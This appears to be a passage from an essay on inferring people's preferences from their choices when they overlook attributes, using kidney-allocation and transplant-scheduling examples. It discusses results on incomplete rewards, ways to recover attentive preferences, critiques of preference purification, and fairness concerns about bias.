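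Suppose a transplant centre divides ten hours of staff time between preparing patients for surgery and looking after them afterwards. A scheduling program learned its reward from managers who overlooked aftercare, so it counts only preparation. The last two columns show the true value of each schedule under two assumptions about how much aftercare matters. The value is the sum of the natural logarithms of the two numbers of hours under the first assumption, and the sum of their square roots under the second.

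| Preparation | Aftercare | True value (logarithms) | True value (square roots) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 hours | 5 hours | 3.22 | 4.47 |
| 9 hours | 1 hour | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| 9.9 hours | 0.1 hours | −0.01 | 3.46 |
| 9.99 hours | 0.01 hours | −2.30 | 3.26 |

The program prefers each row to the one above it. With logarithms, the true value falls without limit as aftercare approaches zero. For any level of true value, however low, every schedule that reaches it includes at least some minimum amount of aftercare. The program can always get a higher score by cutting aftercare below that minimum, so if it keeps optimising, the true value will eventually fall below that level.

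Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens with every incomplete reward if and only if gains in other attributes can never offset extreme losses in one. More exactly, for any level of true value, the achievable states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set. The square roots break this condition. With them, losing all the aftercare is bad, but the true value never falls below 3.16.

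The result also depends on how many hours the machine moves from aftercare to preparation. If the centre starts with two hours of preparation and eight of aftercare, moving to five of each raises the true value from 2.77 to 3.22 under the logarithmic formula, but moving more lowers it. An incomplete reward can therefore help at first and do harm later.

The attributes must also compete for resources. A program that chooses between patients on a list can't improve its score for that choice by making anyone wait longer. If waiting time is unrelated to what the program counts, a program that ignores it will pick the person who has waited longer about half the time. But if people who have waited longer tend to have fewer years of life to gain, the program will keep passing them over. Freedman and colleagues' design limits the damage further, because the learned weights only break ties and so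 can't reduce the number of transplants in a round.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend adjusting the reward as its effects become apparent. That would work for the transplant centre if someone noticed the lack of aftercare, but the managers who supplied the reward had already overlooked aftercare.

### Four ways to respond

The simplest response is to copy what the person does. Imitating Maya's choices, including their randomness, would give the kidney to A 60% of the time. This avoids the extreme outcomes in the theorem because an imitator doesn't push any score as high as possible. But it repeats her mistake of leaving something out for every patient, and if her choices change between sessions, someone still has to decide which session's choices to copy.

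A second option is to estimate what Maya would choose with full attention. Unlike with sales tax, there is no benchmark for how many years of life should count as much as a year of waiting. A researcher could highlight the waiting times and see how her choices change, but would first have to suspect that she was overlooking them.

Her early choices might serve as a substitute. Suppose the fitted weight on waiting time is 0.10 in her first session and 0.02 in her last. If she attended fully at first and then got tired, her attention has fallen to 20% and the machine should use 0.10. If she thought about it and decided waiting matters less, it should use 0.02. The estimate therefore depends on why the weight fell, which Keswani and colleagues say choices can't show.

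The machine could instead ask Maya, as the robot did about the laptop. If it asks whether waiting time should count, she can say yes. If it asks an open question, she may forget waiting time again, as people in the first kidney survey seem to have forgotten dependents. Her answer may also conflict with what she does later, as it did for the participant who had ruled out work hours.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose a more elaborate way of asking. They define a person's values as what the person attends to when making a choice, counting only what matters to them for its own sake. An interview turns each value into a written card. Participants then judge whether one value is wiser than another in a given situation, and their judgments form a network called a *moral graph*.

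On this definition, if Maya never attends to waiting time, fairness to people who have waited is not yet one of her values in this situation. But another participant's card could describe that value, and Maya could recognise it as wiser than her own. The method can therefore introduce a consideration she would not have thought of herself. It still depends on people knowing what they attend to, and we can't tell from a ranking of cards how many years of waiting should outweigh a year of life.

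The fourth response is to let people deliberate before the machine learns from them. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining interviews with citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses a policy and tries to agree. The four people who changed their minds in the interviews show that even a short conversation can bring up new considerations.

It is harder to tell whether deliberation improves people's judgements. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people's judgements about kidneys varied with the feedback they received and who gave it. An assembly could reach different conclusions depending on which expert spoke first. Organisers could check this by giving several groups the same material in different orders. If the groups disagreed, a machine would have little reason to treat any one group's conclusion as what people really want.

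For an oversight like Maya's, it seems best to start by asking her about a list of named features and then showing her what her answers imply for particular patients. This takes little effort, and she can correct the result. An assembly makes more sense for a policy that applies to everyone, and its participants can also raise features missing from the list.

### Is there a fully attentive preference to find?

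Estimating what Maya would choose with full attention assumes that there is an answer. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. When economists find that people make mistakes, they often try to reconstruct what those people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues call this *preference purification*. They argue that it implicitly treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, so that removing the shell's errors would reveal the agent's consistent preferences.

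Attention may help form people's preferences as well as obscure them. Suppose Maya gives waiting time a weight of 0.10 when the form lists it first and 0.05 when the form lists it last, even though she reads every line both times. The form has to use some order, and neither order obviously reveals her true preference better than the other, so there may be no single weight for a machine to infer.

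The philosopher Daniel Hausman disputed their criticism. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues accept that he does not fully endorse the approach they were attacking. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which is about how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which is about whether their attitudes fit together. If Maya believes that long waits should count and her choices ignore them, her attitudes don't fit together. We can say this without supposing that a perfect reasoner inside her has already worked out the answer.

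Another reply is that true preferences may depend on the context. Perhaps waiting time matters more to Maya when patients are suffering on dialysis than when they are fairly well. Researchers would then have to find out which differences between situations matter to her, instead of treating every change in her choices as an error. This reply is less convincing when her choices change with the order of lines on a form, since she would presumably say that the order should make no difference.

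*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result based on four principles. One is that what is good for a person should not depend on the context, and another is that the person's own choices should determine it. These two conflict when people's choices change with the context. If Maya chooses patient A with one form and patient B with another, a machine can't follow both choices and also treat one patient as the better choice regardless of the form.

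The objection is most damaging to attempts to recover precise weights and has less force against a simple correction. If someone shows Maya that B has waited nine years, and she says she missed that and wants to change her answer, the machine can accept the change without a theory of an inner self.

### Whose standards count

Maya thinks waiting time should count, so she falls short of her own standards when she overlooks it. Suppose Victor reads the same line, thinks about it, and decides that waiting time is irrelevant. He has neglected nothing by his own standards, though he may still be morally wrong. Better data on his attention would only confirm that he left out waiting time deliberately.

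Choices and surveys can't settle which attributes should morally count. Freedman and colleagues kept the attributes that more people wanted to include than to exclude. That is a reasonable way to design a policy, but 80 votes for counting age do not prove that the 10 people who objected were wrong. Deciding whether a younger patient has a stronger claim to a kidney requires moral argument.

Ignoring a factor can also be right. Almost all the people interviewed about allocating kidneys said that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not count. Freedman and colleagues left race out of their patient descriptions, partly because people often have biases that they reject and would not want a machine to learn.

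Trying to restore full attention could do harm here. Suppose a judge disregards a defendant's race but has a bias that would give it a weight of −0.5 if the judge attended to it. The effective weight is 0 × −0.5 = 0, and the judge would want it to stay at zero. A machine that estimated the judge's fully attentive choices would use −0.5, which would multiply the odds of a favourable decision by 0.61 and replace the judge's fair decision with a biased one.

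Leaving race out of the data doesn't guarantee fair treatment, because other features can correlate with race. Several interviewees opposed counting criminal records because of existing biases in society. A program that never sees race could still disadvantage one racial group by penalising past convictions. Checking for this requires comparing how the program treats people of different races, even though the program itself should ignore race.
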